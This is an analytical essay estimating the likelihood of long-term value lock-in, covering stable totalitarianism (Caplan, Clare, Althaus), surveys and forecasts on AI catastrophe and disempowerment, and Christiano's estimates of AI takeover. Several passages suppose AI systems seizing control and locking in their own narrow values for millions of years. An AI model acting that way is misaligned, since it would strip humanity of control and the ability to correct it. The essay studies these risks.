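The Chinese studies make it plausible that AI already helps some governments suppress protest. Over a decade or two, that could keep in power a few governments that would otherwise have fallen. The gradual route to lock-in may require no more than this at first. If AGI arrives in 2033, the Metaculus median forecast, a government in office today has to last only seven more years to be able to use it.

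The record of present AI systems neither confirms nor refutes the case for lasting lock-in. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* notes that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades, and facial recognition has not been in wide use long enough to show whether it changes this. The case for lock-in also depends on AI that can command an army or replace a ruler, which the systems in these studies can't do.

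Even a perfect record would leave the question open. Suppose that 50 autocracies used AI for ten years and none of them fell, which would be 500 years of rule without a collapse. If each had a 0.6% chance of falling in any year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapse:

0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the record would therefore rule out only annual risks above 0.6%. At that risk, half of the regimes would fall within about 115 years, and only about one in 400 would last a millennium. All 50 would have to survive for about 86 years to show, by the same standard, that such regimes had an even chance of lasting a thousand years. They would have to survive for about 86,000 years to show an even chance of lasting a million, the shortest period that Finnveden and colleagues would count as lock-in.

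## How likely lock-in is judged to be

Many people have argued that lock-in could happen, but few have published a probability that it will. The economist Bryan Caplan and the researcher Stephen Clare have each estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism, which is only one way lock-in could happen. An AI system might instead lock in its own values, or a democratic world government might lock in human rights. Expert surveys contain many more estimates, but they are for related events such as human extinction.

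### Two estimates of stable totalitarianism

Caplan's 2008 estimate of 5% covers any world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand. It therefore includes a government that lasts 1,500 years, which would be far too short for lock-in.

He also gave estimates for particular circumstances, which 80,000 Hours quotes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. If the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, his probability drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, his probability rises to 25%. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would matter much less, with a probability of 3% if people keep their reproductive freedom and 10% if governments regulate the technology extensively. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 25% equals his overall 5%. His estimate therefore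 depends heavily on the prospects for world government, so anyone who thinks AI makes world conquest or unification more likely than it seemed in 2008 has a reason to raise it.

Clare wrote the 80,000 Hours article and made his own estimate for "roughly the next century". He multiplied three probabilities:

- 25% that new technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible for rulers to entrench themselves permanently
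- 25% that a leader or group then tries
- 5% that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0031

That is 0.31%, or 1 in 320, which the article rounds to 0.3% and "about 1 in 330". Clare set the chance of success low because a would-be eternal dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance at home and abroad, and prepare for unforeseeable social changes. He says the true figure could be much higher or lower than 5%.

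If the risk were the same in every century, Caplan's 5% over ten centuries would be about 0.5% per century, less than twice Clare's figure. But Clare knew Caplan's estimate, so the similarity is weak evidence that either is right. The assumption of constant risk also fits poorly with the view that AI makes this century unusually dangerous.

### The figure of 1 in 30,000

David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, praised Clare's article in a forum comment but said it put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, almost a hundred times lower than 1 in 320. The article's summary says only "below 1%", which is compatible with both figures.

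Althaus may have read an earlier version, since 80,000 Hours said when it posted the article on the EA Forum that it had already updated the text in response to feedback. Another possible explanation is a misplaced percent sign, because 0.3% is 0.003 as a decimal, and 0.003% is about 1 in 33,000. Both explanations are guesses, but the three factors in the article do give 1 in 320.

Althaus agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. He thought a totalitarian or fanatical regime was considerably more likely, "perhaps even more than 1%", to control a smaller but significant part of that future and cause enormous suffering indefinitely.

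One of Althaus's reasons is that autocracies often cooperate. Clare expects most countries to resist a rising totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for all of them. Althaus replies that Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan were allies, and that Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela now seem to form a loose alliance. He guesses that autocracies produce 20–25% of the world's output. If they kept that share and never reformed, a coalition of them might control a similar share of the future. Whether other countries would let this continue depends on how easily they could attack and how much they would sacrifice to end abuses abroad.

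His other reason is that fanatics might use AGI to make the world fit their beliefs instead of giving those beliefs up. In a pilot survey he ran, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners.

The extrapolation from output is weak because a country's share of the world economy can change greatly within a few decades, as China's has. The pilot survey is also weak evidence, since it measured the opinions of people who don't run states. But Althaus's broader point reveals a gap in Clare's calculation, whose third factor requires a decisive advantage over every rival. Clare himself suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by taking over one very powerful country and entrenching itself there. That country's rulers could buy, copy or steal the AI they needed without having such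 an advantage. The 0.3% is therefore better read as an estimate for world domination. A regime that held one country forever would count as stable totalitarianism, but not as global value lock-in while other powers held different values.

### Which factor matters most

Doubling any of Clare's three factors doubles the result, but the factors differ in how far they can rise.

| Change to Clare's figures | Chance of stable totalitarianism |
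|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Technology is certain to make it possible (25% to 100%) | 1.25% |
| Someone is certain to try (25% to 100%) | 1.25% |
| An attempt is as likely to succeed as to fail (5% to 50%) | 3.1% |
| An attempt is ten times less likely to succeed (5% to 0.5%) | 0.03% |

Forecasts of AGI affect only the first factor. If lock-in becomes feasible 30 years after AGI, the LEAP experts' dates imply about a 63% chance that it becomes feasible by 2100. Using 63% instead of 25% raises Clare's result to 0.8%. Earlier AGI dates alone could raise it to at most 1.25%, the result if lock-in were certain to become feasible by 2100. Someone who is almost sure that AGI won't arrive this century would put the figure close to zero.

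Clare's 25% chance of an attempt seems low. His article describes Chinese emperors who took immortality elixirs and Kim Il-Sung, who received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Wanting to live longer is not the same as wanting to fix a country's values forever, but many rulers would have the opportunity over a century. If 20 rulers each had a 5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is

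1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Several of them might try, and each attempt would bring another chance of success. If each attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one ruler would both try and succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Multiplying by Clare's 25% for feasibility gives 1.2%, four times his result. The number of rulers and their chance of trying are invented, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent. If the same defences would defeat every attempt, the true chance is lower.

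The chance of success has the most room to rise, and there is little evidence about it. Rulers who see no hope of success are less likely to try, which is a reason to put the chance above 5%. But Hitler tried and lost, and the leading AI developers are only months apart, so a decisive advantage would be hard to gain unless progress accelerated sharply. Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive could still differ by a factor of ten or more on the likelihood of lock-in because they disagree about the chance of success.

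### Disempowerment and AI takeover

Neither the survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security nor LEAP's ninth wave included a question about the probability of lock-in, though both covered other AI disasters. One difficulty with such a question is that forecasting organisations like to score their forecasts, and they could not score this one for at least a thousand years.

The Summit's organisers asked for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer among the 59 respondents was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Because the respondents work on existential risk, they probably gave higher answers than AI researchers in general would.

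This question combines several outcomes, including extinction, which would leave no regime to preserve anyone's values. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might not be bad even then. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence. It is also unclear whether a permanent human dictatorship counts, since nearly everyone would lose power but a human would still hold it. The 25% may therefore exclude the outcome that Clare estimated.

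Wells reports that Paul Christiano, in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, found it hard to quantify the "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, but called it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes governments will intervene and make the real figure lower.

Paul Christiano, interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. His coin-flip estimate for three years is higher than the 27% that a steady 10% a year would give, partly because it assumes full-speed development and partly because he expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

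An AI takeover would not automatically be lock-in. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes a September statement in which Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People might never regain control and the world's values could still keep changing, if the AI systems competed with one another or built successors with different goals. But some takeovers would probably lead to lock-in. Suppose that half of the Summit's 25% is loss of control to AI systems, and that in half of those cases the systems keep a narrow set of values for millions of years:

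25% × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

That is about 20 times Clare's estimate for a dictator. Both halves are invented, but the comparison would reverse only if they were far too high. If the Summit's median is right, AI systems therefore seem more likely than a human regime to lock in their values. An AI takeover would also prevent a dictator from locking in anything afterwards.

### Catastrophes and failing democracies

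*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. A single plane crash caused by AI could meet this threshold, so the forecasts are almost no direct evidence about lock-in. They may be indirectly relevant, since Caplan worries that fear of global disasters will lead governments to adopt policies, such as widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian movement could later take over.

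The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers depended strongly on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert saw only a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 50% chance of takeover. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If even one takeover in five did kill that many, his estimate would imply a 10% chance of catastrophe, ten times the panel's figure. The panel answered five months before his lecture, and he said that developments over the previous three to six months had been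 "extremely alarming". New information could explain some of the gap, but probably not a tenfold difference.

Another LEAP question, more relevant to lock-in by a regime, was about how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian now, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies in the group would become authoritarian, for a total of four or more. The chance of five or more was 5%.

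This is a forecast of democratic decline, not of lasting entrenchment, let alone lock-in, because a country that becomes authoritarian by 2040 may be a democracy again by 2060. It bears mainly on Clare's second factor. If there were four large authoritarian economies instead of two, there would probably be more rulers able and willing to attempt lock-in, but those rulers would also have more reason to fear one another.

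### What AI researchers worry about most

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The figure comes from a University College London survey emailed to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the responses. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, nearly two years before the *Nature* report.

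A total of 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team then sorted the answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4% and concentration of power to 3.9%.

These percentages reflect how researchers rank their worries, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about fake videos, which are already causing harm. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as able to predict such outcomes and left no room for other ways of describing risk.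 Their open question avoids this problem, but its answers can't replace probability estimates.

The 3% also depends on how the team divided the answers. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the five categories add up to 12%, which is slightly more than malicious use but still a minority of researchers. The true share is lower if some answers fell into several of them.

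Concentration of power is the more relevant category for lock-in by a regime. It includes worries about any small group that controls AI, and the team's example was about companies that control computing power and data. These answers don't show how many researchers fear a permanent dictatorship.

A smaller survey shows that people can take a risk seriously without thinking it likely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both.

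### Wanting more work on a risk

The Summit's organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should devote more or less effort to various dangers. For AI-enabled human takeover, which includes a permanent authoritarian state, 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) answered "more" or "much more". On a scale from −2 to +2, the average answer was +0.78. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, mainly because respondents who expected AGI after 2032 wanted less work on that risk.

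The organisers asked about changes to current effort, and the answers depend on how much work respondents believed was already under way. The answers therefore don't show that respondents thought a human takeover more likely than an AI takeover. One respondent considered all the risks extremely important and answered according to which seemed most neglected. Another chose "more" for human takeover partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily. The wording also left open whether total spending would grow, which would let a respondent ask for more work on every danger instead of having to take it from another.

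The answers show that many specialists now treat human takeover as a serious possibility. Attendees who shared essays at the meeting broadly agreed that concentration of power and lock-in "could be equally important to alignment". A risk's importance also depends on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone can prevent it. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% but still encourages some people to work on it, because the outcome would be so terrible and it knows of nobody who works on the problem full time.
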